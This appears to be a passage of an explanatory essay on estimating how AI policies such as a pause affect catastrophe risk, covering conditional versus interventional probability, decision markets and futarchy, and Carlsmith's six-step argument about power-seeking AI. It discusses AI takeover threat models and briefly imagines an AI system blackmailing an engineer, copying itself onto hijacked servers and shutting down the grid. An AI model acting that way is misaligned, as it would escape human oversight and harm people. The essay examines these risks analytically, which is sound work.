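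*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gives a real example. FutureSearch asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 how likely an event caused mainly by AI was to do more than $1 billion of damage, first if the United States passed a legislative pause on frontier training before the end of 2026, and then if it didn't. The answers were about 62 percent and 8 percent. The model put the chance of a pause at only 1.5 percent, explaining that a Congress and president so opposed to one would hardly pass it within weeks unless some shock had changed their minds. The same shock would also bring the damage. The two answers therefore don't show that a pause would make such an event eight times as likely, though a reader could easily conclude that. FutureSearch considers the model's reasoning good but thinks it answered the wrong question.

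### A pause that looks harmful but helps

Some made-up numbers make the mistake easier to see. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the danger from AI is high, and otherwise it is low. The government has an 80 percent chance of pausing if the danger is high and a 10 percent chance if it is low. A pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 25 percent if the danger is high, and from 5 to 4 percent if it is low. The table shows the outcomes in 10,000 such futures.

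| Danger | Pause? | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 2,400 | 600 | 25% |
| High | No | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Low | Yes | 700 | 28 | 4% |
| Low | No | 6,300 | 315 | 5% |

Of the 3,100 futures with a pause, 628 end in catastrophe, so P(catastrophe|pause) is about 20 percent. Of the 6,900 futures without a pause, 555 end in catastrophe, so P(catastrophe|no pause) is about 8 percent.

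Now suppose someone imposes a pause in all 10,000 futures, whatever the danger. Catastrophe follows in 750 of the 3,000 dangerous futures and 280 of the 7,000 safer ones, or 10.3 percent overall. If someone instead prevents a pause in all of them, the figures are 1,200 and 350, or 15.5 percent overall.

| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability of catastrophe | 20.3% | 8.0% |
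| Probability of catastrophe if someone imposes the policy | 10.3% | 15.5% |

Imposing a pause prevents a third of the catastrophes, even though the conditional probability of catastrophe is two and a half times as high with a pause as without one.

### Interventional probability

The figures in the bottom row are interventional probabilities, written P(Y|do X) because someone brings X about by choice. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who describes causes with a set of equations, one for each variable. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that to work out the effect of an intervention, one replaces the equation for X with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the pause example, this removes the equation that made a pause depend on the danger, so the danger is high in 30 percent of futures whether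 or not there is a pause.

The two kinds of probability differ only in how they weight the dangerous and the safer futures:

P(Y|X) = P(Y|X, high) × P(high|X) + P(Y|X, low) × P(low|X)

P(Y|do X) = P(Y|X, high) × P(high) + P(Y|X, low) × P(low)

The danger is high in 77 percent of the futures with a pause, so the dangerous futures have a weight of 77 percent in the conditional probability, compared with 30 percent in the interventional probability. Statisticians call a common cause, such as the danger here, a confounder.

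The second formula is right only if we have the causes the right way round. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains that the effect of an intervention depends on the causal model behind the probabilities, and that the probabilities alone don't reveal that model. Suppose that pauses produced the high danger, for instance by letting spare computing power pile up until capabilities jumped. Every count in the first table could stay the same, but imposing a pause would now give 20 percent, against 8 percent without one. People who agreed on all the counts could still disagree about whether to pause, and only evidence about what causes what could settle the disagreement.

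### The same error in favour of a pause

The error can also make continuing look worse than it is. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes the same error for donors, whose decision to fund a project is itself evidence that it will succeed, because they would have turned down one that looked likely to fail. In the same way, a pause may be a sign that careful people are in charge, and their care could explain some of the better outcomes expected after a pause.

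Suppose relations between the United States and China are good with probability 0.4. Governments pause AI development with probability 0.6 if relations are good and 0.05 if they are bad. Suppose also that a pause is slightly harmful, raising the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 6 percent if relations are good and from 20 to 22 percent if they are bad. The risk is then about 8 percent when governments pause and about 17 percent when they don't, so a campaigner could claim that continuing development doubles the risk. But imposing a pause regardless of relations would make the risk 15.6 percent, compared with 14.0 percent if a pause were ruled out.

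The 7 percent risk that we gave the verified treaty in the earlier table may have the same problem. Anyone who reached that figure by picturing a world in which Washington and Beijing trust each other enough to sign would be crediting the treaty with the benefits of the trust. The warning against slowing down can rest on the same mistake. If American companies slow down because investors have pulled out, a rival will probably take the lead, but that is weak evidence of what would happen if Congress chose a slowdown while the companies were thriving.

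### Betting on what a policy will do

Some people hope to get better estimates of a policy's effects from prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20 percent. In a conditional prediction market, the exchange cancels every bet and returns the money if a stated condition isn't met.

The economist Robin Hanson wants to govern by such markets, in a system he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on how high it would be if a proposal became law and if it didn't. *Futarchy* gives the basic rule that a proposal becomes law when the market clearly estimates that it would increase expected welfare. Hanson argues that betting rewards people who know something and drives out those who don't, and that orange juice futures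 have improved on the government's weather forecasts. *Conditional Markets* applies the idea to war. Traders would bet on whether war breaks out if American troops move and if they stay, and decision-makers would compare the two prices.

Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (July 2026) used a Senate race to argue for decision markets. After a new scandal, the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of Maine's Democratic primary rose from 9 to 96 percent, and the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54 to 63 percent. Dividing that 9-point gain by 0.87, the increase in the probability that he would drop out, suggests that Platner was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This assumes that the scandal affected the party's chances in no other way. Marginal Revolution concluded that refunded bets would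 give a cleaner estimate of what a decision maker needs to know.

Refunded bets would give the conditional probability more directly, but they wouldn't remove the confounder. If Platner was likely to drop out only after a scandal, a bet on the Democrats winning without Platner was partly a bet on how much the scandal would hurt them.

### Dynomight's two coins

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight has argued since 2022 that prices in conditional markets don't measure causal effects. Traders make money by predicting what happens in cases where the condition is met, whatever the reason. In the pause example, a contract that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe is worth about 20 cents in the market for a pause and 8 cents in the market for no pause. A trader who traded on the figures the government needs, 10.3 and 15.5 cents, would lose money.

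Anders_H had already made the general point in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), with an example in which the choice of president has no effect on whether North Korea attacks. The chance of an attack is two in seven regardless of who is made president. But whether Kim Jong-un stays in power affects both the election and the attack, so the chance is one in three among the cases where Hillary Clinton wins and one in four among those where Jeb Bush wins. Voters who relied on the market prices would choose Bush, even though choosing him would not make an attack less likely.

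Dynomight argues, with a thought experiment about two coins, that the problem can remain even if the prices themselves determine the decision. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. People bet on each coin landing heads. A day before betting closes, the organiser reveals which way coin B always lands. When betting closes, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the bets on the other.

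Coin A is slightly better at the outset, but a contract on B is worth much more. If B always lands heads, its price jumps, the organiser flips it and the contract pays $1. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and everyone who bet on B gets a refund. Traders who buy B at any price below $1 therefore can't lose money. Bolton Bailey set up this market on the betting site Manifold, and traders soon bid coin B up to 90 percent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

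### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices are badly biased but thinks markets can avoid the problem, which he calls decision selection bias. It arises when new information comes out after traders set a price, and the decision-maker then uses that information. In the coin market, the price of B became accurate by the close, after the organiser revealed the coin.

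Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the bias lasts until the close. Every day the organiser draws a whole number from 1 to 30, settles the markets at once on a 1, reveals the coin on a 2, and otherwise waits. Settlement and the reveal are equally likely to come first. If B has the higher price, its buyers have an even chance of an immediate flip, which pays off 59 percent of the time, and an even chance of the bet that can't lose. For a contract that costs p dollars, the expected gain is zero when

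½ × (0.59 − p) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − p) = 0,

which gives a price of about 74 cents. If the markets then settled before the reveal, the organiser would flip B, the worse coin.

Hanson's answer is to open a separate market just before each moment when a decision might be made, with waiting as one of the options. He sets two more conditions:

- People with access to the decision maker's information must be free to trade, so that the prices reflect it.
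- The decision maker must announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand, so that traders needn't worry about a later decision based on something they don't know.

*Decision Selection Bias* (Overcoming Bias), also by Hanson, explains why these conditions matter. Conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices don't reflect. In Hanson's example, a company's directors know what its shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, but traders know only the range of possibilities. The prices can then favour keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss. Hanson built the example as a worst case and thinks such reversals are rare.

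A company board might meet these conditions, but it is hard to see how a government deciding on an AI pause could. Intelligence officials would have to either publish what they knew about Chinese laboratories or bet on it. A pause would also take months to negotiate, and both the danger and the law's chances of passing could change in that time.

In January 2026, Scott Alexander proposed a partial remedy in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. People would bet today on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. In his example, economic growth is always 3 percentage points higher under the Democrats, but an oil discovery would both raise growth and help the Republicans win. Ordinary conditional prices would show a gap of only 1.4 points, while bets on the eve-of-election prices would show the full 3.

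The remedy works perfectly in the pause example if everyone knows by the eve of the vote whether the danger is high. If it is high, the prices that day would be 25 cents with a pause and 40 cents without one, and if it is low, they would be 4 cents and 5 cents. Today, the expected values of those prices are 10.3 cents with a pause and 15.5 cents without one, which equal the interventional probabilities. Alexander concedes that some bias would remain if the decision depended on facts that bettors still didn't know. Classified intelligence could be one of them.

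### When prices make the decision

Hanson's other safeguard is to have the prices determine the decision. Critics have since argued that this changes what the prices mean, because a policy's adoption is then evidence of what other traders know.

Suppose a law would end safety testing of AI models if the market put the risk of catastrophe lower without testing than with it. Testing cuts the risk from 40 to 35 percent if the danger is high and from 3 to 2 percent if it is low. The danger is again high with probability 0.3, and each trader has only a private hint about it. Suppose traders also expect the market to end testing 80 percent of the time if the danger is low but only 20 percent of the time if it is high. A bet on catastrophe without testing then mostly covers cases where the danger is low, so it is worth about 7 cents, while a bet on catastrophe with testing is worth about 23. At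 those prices the law ends testing, even though requiring testing would lower the risk from 14.1 to 11.9 percent.

Defenders of futarchy reasonably reply that traders whose bets are about to tip the decision can no longer count on a refund, so they have to think about what the policy would do. The bias should therefore shrink as a decision gets close, and it disappears if everyone has the same information about the danger. But the bias is worst when traders know different things, which is when markets are supposed to be most useful.

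Traders can also have a reason to bet dishonestly. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if the option with the best forecast is always chosen, no scoring rule always rewards truthful forecasts. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

Suppose option A has an 80 percent chance of success and already trades at 80 cents, while option B has a 60 percent chance but trades at 30 cents. An informed trader can make money only on B, and only if B is chosen. The trader buys B until it reaches 60 cents and sells A until it falls to 55. If nobody corrects the price of A in time, B is chosen, and the exchange refunds the trader's dishonest bets on A.

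Manifold users chose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors based on market prices. They won 4–3 against an opponent who could also bet for part of each round. Random moves would have won about half the time, so this is very weak evidence that deciding by market works.

### Deciding a few cases at random

Randomised trials remove confounding by assigning treatments at random, and a government could do the same with some of its policies. In one of Hanson's designs, officials roll two dice, and if both show a one, they toss a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Only the bets on what happens after a double one matter. The result of the toss doesn't depend on the danger, so in the pause example these bets would be worth 10.3 and 15.5 cents.

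The bets must cover only the cases decided at random. If a coin flip decided 5 percent of the possible futures in the pause example but people bet on all of them, the price would fall only from 20.3 to 19.5 cents for a pause and rise only from 8.0 to 8.3 cents for no pause.

Hanson also suggests a more limited version, in which the government randomly rejects about 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise adopt. In the pause example, catastrophe would follow in 32 percent of the cases where a pause was randomly rejected and 20 percent of those where it went ahead. This comparison shows how much a pause helps in futures where the government wants one, which are mostly dangerous, but not what a pause would do in other futures.

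Random selection suits a long series of small decisions. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a scheme for betting on whether scientific findings will hold up when the studies are repeated. Only bets on studies randomly selected for repetition pay out. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being repeated, those bets pay 20 times as much, so an accurate forecast earns as much on average as it would if every study were repeated. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that a decision maker who uses such a method to choose between policies must sometimes take an option forecast to be worse.

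For a single national decision, the harm from sometimes choosing at random may be smaller than it sounds. Traders respond to the promise of a lottery, so they don't need to have seen many draws. Suppose Congress gave a coin toss a 5 percent chance of deciding on the pause, and otherwise followed the forecasts. There would be a 2.5 percent chance of the toss picking the worse option. With the numbers in the pause example, this would add 0.13 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, compared with 5.2 for choosing the wrong policy outright.

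The practical obstacles are much larger. Congress would have to follow the coin flip on one of its most important decisions ever, and traders who doubted that it would do so would go back to guessing what might make it follow the result. Anders_H noted that political decisions are often one-off events for a whole country, which makes a trial very hard to run.

The exchange would also refund any given bet 97.5 percent of the time, since a bet counts only if the decision is left to the coin and the coin picks the option the bet is about. The Manifold newsletter points out that people who can earn 4 percent in a savings account have little reason to tie up money correcting a price when they will probably get it back. Someone who bet correctly on loss of control might also not survive to collect the winnings. A company with an interest in the decision, however, could push the price in its favor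 and usually recover its stake.

Governments could more easily randomise smaller measures. A regulator might draw lots to decide which companies receive outside evaluators first, then compare how many dangerous faults each group finds. That would provide causal evidence about whether evaluators help find faults, but only indirect evidence about catastrophe.

### Asking for the causal effect

Without a lottery, the best option is to ask forecasters directly for the causal effect and word the question so that they don't answer a different one. FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option. It relies on this approach only when a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse.

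A grant usually meets all four. A pause passed by Congress does not, since hundreds of legislators would decide and a later Congress could repeal it. FutureSearch says it hasn't fixed its own pause example. Its evidence that the wording works comes from reading the forecaster's reasoning. Researchers can test the wording more strictly in simulated worlds, where they know the true effects.

For the two warnings, a question could borrow the coin toss without requiring a real one:

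*On 1 March 2027 the Senate ties on a bill that limits how fast American companies may improve frontier models until the end of 2029. The House has passed the bill and the president will sign it. The vice president breaks the tie by tossing a coin. If the bill fails, Congress will not vote on another before 2030. Given what was publicly known on 28 February, how likely is it that AI systems that nobody can shut down will kill at least 10 million people by the end of 2035 (a) if the coin passes the bill, and (b) if it defeats it?*

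The same question can be used to examine the warning against slowing if the outcome is changed to a rival government dictating American foreign and defence policy. Because (a) and (b) involve the same Senate, the difference between the answers is the effect of the bill in that situation, though a Senate that ties on such a bill may be more frightened than today's. People who run expert workshops can use the same method when they ask conditional questions.

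The question should also state the background facts that matter most, such as how far American companies are ahead and whether a serious AI accident has already happened. If forecasters disagree about how dangerous AI is, it helps to ask each of them for several numbers:

- How likely is it that the danger is already high?
- If it is high, how likely is catastrophe with the bill and without it?
- If it is low, how likely is catastrophe with the bill and without it?

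The organiser can then combine the answers as in the pause example, giving high danger the same weight with and without the bill.

Only facts from before the decision belong in the background. "Suppose the United States slows down and China goes on at its present pace" fixes China's reaction in advance, but China might speed up or slow down in response, and that may be a large part of the effect. "Suppose companies spend the extra time on alignment" assumes a better bill than the one being assessed. FutureSearch likewise instructs the forecaster to let other people respond to the decision.

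Asking forecasters for their reasons also helps show whether they have estimated the bill's effect. A forecaster who writes that Congress would pass such a bill only after a disaster has answered the conditional question (how likely catastrophe is if the bill passes) and should try again. If the reason is that companies would stockpile chips during the limit and race ahead when it ended, the forecaster is describing an effect of the bill.

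## Breaking the claim into steps and estimating each

A forecaster who gives reasons usually describes several events, each leading to the next. Writing these down as separate steps, with a probability for each, makes it easier to see where two people disagree. The forecaster can then multiply the probabilities, but only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. For three steps A, B and C,

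P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

The formula holds for any three events. People go wrong when they put bad estimates into it or forget that the disaster could also happen another way.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the fear of losing control of AI into a chain of six steps and estimated how likely it was that all six would come true by 2070. The last step involves an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

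| Step | Estimate in 2021 | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how they could gain power. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
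| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

In the fourth step of his argument, Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that power-seeking AI would cause a trillion dollars of damage. That would have seemed far-fetched to most people in 2021, but he put it that high because he had already assumed that companies badly want such systems and that dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones. He didn't go higher mainly because he expected smaller accidents to come first and people to learn from them.

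Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent in May 2022, without revising the separate steps in the report. In late 2025, as he left for a job at Anthropic, he wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, without giving a date by which this would happen. Five years of progress should have changed the estimates for the first two steps most. If we treat both steps as certain and keep his other four numbers, the total is 9.9 percent.

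To use the chain to warn against continuing, we have to estimate the steps separately for each policy. Suppose the first two steps are certain and Carlsmith's other numbers describe the present pace. Suppose also that a verified treaty would lower steps 3, 4 and 5 to 30, 50 and 30 percent. These treaty figures are invented, but they cut the total from 9.9 to 4.3 percent, and a critic can ask how the treaty would lower the probability of each step.

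Critics can also say exactly which step they reject. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the usual argument for steps 3 and 4, which is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. He thinks this argument treats three claims as one: that power would help a system achieve its goals, that the system would seek power, and that it would seek so much that humanity permanently lost control. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

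Anyone who accepted step 4 only because power is useful should lower their estimate. But the argument doesn't show that AI systems will have scruples. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. But its refusal is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do when acting on its own.

### Six steps against slowing down

People who warn against slowing AI development often say only that if the United States slows down, China will take over. That claim depends on about as many steps as Carlsmith's argument, but they are left unstated. The next table lists them for the law described earlier, a three-year limit that binds only American companies. All the numbers are illustrative.

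| Step | Illustrative estimate | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The law really does slow the best American companies. | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Chinese companies do not slow down. | 85% | 68% |
| 3. China takes the lead in AI. | 50% | 34% |
| 4. The lead gives China a large military advantage. | 50% | 17% |
| 5. China uses the advantage to dictate American foreign and defence policy. | 45% | 7.7% |
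| 6. It goes on doing so for at least five years. | 80% | 6.1% |

Step 2 is uncertain, even though China has signed no agreement, because its companies may rely partly on copying American models. If they do, a delay in America would also delay them. Step 5 is a claim about what Chinese leaders would choose to do, and people who agree on every technical fact can still disagree about it.

The risk from this chain also has to be compared with the risk if Congress passed nothing. Suppose China would then have an 11 percent chance of taking the lead, and the last three steps would be just as likely as before. The risk without the law would be 2.0 percent, so the law would add about four percentage points.

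We gave the two chains the same number of steps because dividing a claim more finely tends to make it look less likely. The last three steps in the argument against slowing multiply to 18 percent. Someone who instead estimated in one step how likely China is to dominate the United States once it has the lead might easily say 40 percent, which would raise the total from 6.1 to 13.6 percent. An advocate could make either warning look weak by splitting it into twelve steps and leaving the rival warning in three. Carlsmith checked his own estimate with a three-step version and again got about 5 percent, though by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

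### How small disagreements multiply

Multiplying five steps at 80 percent each gives 33 percent, while five at 60 percent each give 8 percent. Two people with these estimates differ by only 20 points on each step, but one thinks disaster is four times as likely as the other does. Adding 10 points to each of Carlsmith's estimates, with a cap of 100, gives a result of 13 percent, and subtracting 10 points from each gives less than 2 percent. His own low and high guesses for the steps gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent.

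titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that when people multiply several numbers with independent errors, the results tend to spread over many orders of magnitude. titotal concludes that such estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. That is a good reason to distrust the total, but the separate steps can still be informative.

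*'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a survey in which Bates, whose background is in health economics, asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds such systems. Multiplying the group's average answers gave a 19 percent risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control system, compared with 30 percent for the 14 people who called themselves experts. Most of the gap came from one step, whether a system already causing harm would go on to disempower humanity. The experts put that at 76 percent on average, against 57 percent for the whole group. Both groups thought it nearly certain that companies have an incentive to build such systems, so further argument about that step would have been a waste of time.

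### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through, gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and multiplied the probabilities. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*.

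Silver's most likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent. Suppose there was an even chance in August that Trump's support was solid. If it was, he had a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, and if it wasn't, he had a 10 percent chance. His chance of passing any single stage was then 50 percent, as Silver thought. But his chance of passing all six was 27 percent, because one fact about his support largely decided every stage. Once he had passed four, his support was almost certainly solid, and his chance of passing the other two was 81 percent.

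The AI chains also have hidden facts that affect several steps at once. If alignment turns out to be very hard, steps 3, 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's chain all become more likely. If Chinese researchers are better than Americans think, steps 3 and 4 of the chain against slowing become more likely. A forecaster should therefore imagine reading the news that the earlier steps have happened, and ask what else they could infer from it. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of doing this among the possible biases in his estimate.

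*Multiple stage fallacy* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also blames people's reluctance to give high probabilities. By late March, the market price implied about an 80 percent chance that Trump would win enough delegates, and a 90 percent chance that he would get through the convention if he did. Both numbers would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about how often experts are wrong. But a person who never goes above 80 percent for a single step can't give any ten-step claim more than 11 percent.

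Multiplying the steps also leaves out every route to the disaster that skips a step. Carlsmith notes that researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, and that less capable systems than the ones he describes might seek power too. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the chain against slowing, there is a 32 percent chance that the law fails to slow American companies or that Chinese companies slow down too. If China still has an 11 percent chance of taking the lead in those cases, the risk under the law rises from 6.1 to 6.8 percent.

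Yudkowsky considers breaking a claim into steps and estimating each "a doomed methodology" and recommends that nobody use it. In a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim in one piece can hide how many things have to go wrong for it to come true. titotal makes the same point about presidential campaigns, which are long. A forecaster who ignored their stages would have overestimated earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who faded after a brief lead. Silver's failure seems to be a good reason to improve the conditional estimates rather than go back to a single guess.

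*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues that people can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to disaster and giving each a modest probability. Ten independent routes at 5 percent each give a 40 percent chance that at least one leads to disaster. Few people feel comfortable giving a route a probability as low as 0.1 percent, so the total grows with the length of the list.

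The estimate depends heavily on whether disaster or safety is the outcome that needs many things to happen. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith for asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If safety requires five things to go right and each has an 80 percent chance, humanity has only a 33 percent chance of being safe, whereas the same numbers earlier gave a 33 percent chance of disaster.

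Assessors can test for this effect by having one group estimate the probability of a chain that ends in disaster and another group estimate the probability of a chain that ends in safety. If the two totals don't add up to roughly 100 percent, the framing has influenced the answers. Carlsmith wrote a version of his argument that ends in safety, with a probability of about 95 percent, but he deliberately kept its numbers consistent with the original, so it isn't an independent check.

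### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Detail can also push estimates up. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union then to suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion provides a reason for the suspension, which makes the suspension easier to imagine.

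Detail can make both AI warnings seem more probable than they are. "China will steal an American model, automate its weapons research and drive the US Navy out of the western Pacific" is more gripping than "China will gain a military advantage", but it is less likely. The same is true of a story in which an AI system blackmails an engineer, copies itself onto hijacked servers and shuts down the power grid. People who read a full scenario before estimating its probability, as they do in some forecasting exercises, should allow for this effect.

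The conjunction fallacy makes estimates too high and the multiple-stage fallacy makes them too low, but the two errors won't necessarily cancel out. Bates also asked the survey's respondents for the overall risk directly. Their average answer was 23 percent, compared with 19 percent from multiplying their estimates for the steps. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39 and 30 percent. Either fallacy could explain these gaps, so we can't tell from them which method was more accurate.

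### Which average to use

Forecasters are often unsure what probability to give a step. Suppose the right probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5. The arithmetic mean is (0.01 + 0.5)/2, or 0.255. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.07.

The arithmetic mean is the right estimate of how likely the step is to happen. In 1,000 cases split evenly between a probability of 0.01 and a probability of 0.5, the step would happen in about 5 of the first 500 and 250 of the second, or 255 in total. The geometric mean, 0.07, is the middle of the range measured in multiples, since it is about seven times 0.01 and a seventh of 0.5. It can't serve as the probability of the step, because the geometric mean of the chances that the step *doesn't* happen, 0.99 and 0.5, is about 0.70, and 0.07 and 0.70 don't add up to 1.

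The choice of mean changes the main result of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and did this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to explain why we see no aliens. More than half of the resulting risk estimates were below 3 percent, and the geometric mean of all 5,000 was about 1.6 percent.

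Many of the results were low because the estimates are multiplied together, so a high estimate at one step can't make up for a low one at another. For example, four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent give a total of 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step at 100 percent doesn't change that total.

Commenters correctly objected that 1.6 percent is not the probability of catastrophe, as Bates's own results show. About 5 percent of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50 percent or more, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The arithmetic mean of the risk across all the simulated worlds is just under 10 percent.

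Bates had taken the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This method keeps the probabilities of disaster and safety adding up to 1, but it still underestimates the probability of disaster. For estimates of 0.01 and 0.5, it gives about 0.09, although the step would happen in about a quarter of cases.

Averaging odds geometrically is easier to justify when combining several people's forecasts, because it stops the highest forecast from dominating the result. Whether the survey answers are forecasts to combine or descriptions of different possible worlds is partly a matter of judgement. But a government that has heard all its advisers and still thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 50 percent should act as if it were 25.5 percent.

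Bates replied that the spread of results matters more than any average, which seems right. If the risk is probably tiny but may be enormous, a government has good reason to fund research to find out which. It might then accept a burdensome treaty if the risk is enormous and rely on lighter rules if it is tiny.

The method is also "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", as Bates puts it. Picking each step's answer separately can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containing a dangerous system, even though someone pessimistic about one may well be pessimistic about both. Suppose two steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5. If these probabilities vary independently, the probability that both steps happen is 0.065. If they are always low together or high together, it is 0.125. The geometric mean is 0.005 in either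 case, so a forecaster who looked only at it would miss that the correlation nearly doubles the risk.

### Six tests for a step

A step can make no sense even if it has been given a precise probability. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes six tests for claims about how history could have gone differently. Forecasters can use the same tests on a step that hasn't happened yet. The table applies them to step 5 of Carlsmith's chain and step 3 of the chain against slowing.

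| Test | Harmful AI systems go on to disempower humanity | China takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity: define the cause and the outcome. | Do the systems have to control armies, or would control of most of the economy count? | Is the lead in the best model, in total computing power or in military use? |
| Logical consistency: the assumptions must fit together. | Would governments still let companies set their own pace after $1 trillion of damage? | Can China both depend on copying American models and overtake them? |
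| Historical consistency: change as few known facts as possible. | Companies already set their own pace, so little has to change at the start. | Congress has to pass a strict law, but the chip controls can stay as they are. |
| Theoretical consistency: agree with well-supported theories. | Power helps with many goals, but it doesn't follow that a system would want all of it. | Following a leader is usually easier than going first, so catching up doesn't imply overtaking. |
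| Statistical consistency: agree with well-supported frequencies. | People eventually contain most industrial accidents, though a reactor doesn't plan against its operators. | How often has a country overtaken a leader that held back for three years? |
| Projectability: the assumptions should predict other things that people can check. | As systems improve, they should become harder to stop in tests. | When American companies delay new models, the gap should shrink. |

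*Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) retells an example of the test of logical consistency. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century without railways. One argument for this was that Americans would have invented the car earlier. Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention that implies cars would have arrived 50 years early ought to imply railways too. His objection showed that this argument couldn't support Fogel's claim about growth, but not that the claim was wrong.

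A critic of slowing down makes the kind of mistake Elster described by arguing both that China keeps up mainly by copying American models and that it would race ahead if those models stopped improving. The critic could repair the argument by claiming that Chinese researchers copy because it is cheaper, and could do original work if they had to. A 50 percent estimate for step 3 is justified only if this separate claim is fairly likely to be true.

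The warning against continuing has a similar problem. If "continuing" means that governments leave the companies alone whatever happens, step 5 is quite likely, but few governments would follow that policy after a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith expects serious accidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, and notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. If "continuing" allows for such reactions, the estimate for step 5 has to include the chance that they work, as his 40 percent does.

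Virmajoki thinks the tests are too strict in places. Someone who asks what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at 40 km/h instead of 100 doesn't need to explain why the driver slowed down. Similarly, a forecaster can ask what a law would do without first explaining why Congress passed it.

Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite set of counterfactuals, and they hoped that checking predictions would weed out the worst. Virmajoki doubts that this can happen quickly, because a prediction always depends on extra assumptions, and defenders of a theory can blame those assumptions when the prediction fails. If American companies delayed their models for three months and the gap with China didn't shrink, someone who expects China to take the lead could say that three months was too short. To rule out that excuse, the forecaster has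 to say beforehand how long a delay would be enough.

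## Finding indirect evidence for each step

Carlsmith's percentages were his own judgement, and the ones for the chain against slowing were made up. Better numbers would need evidence, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is enough. They argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2024) that governments shouldn't rely on anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

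### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the estimates

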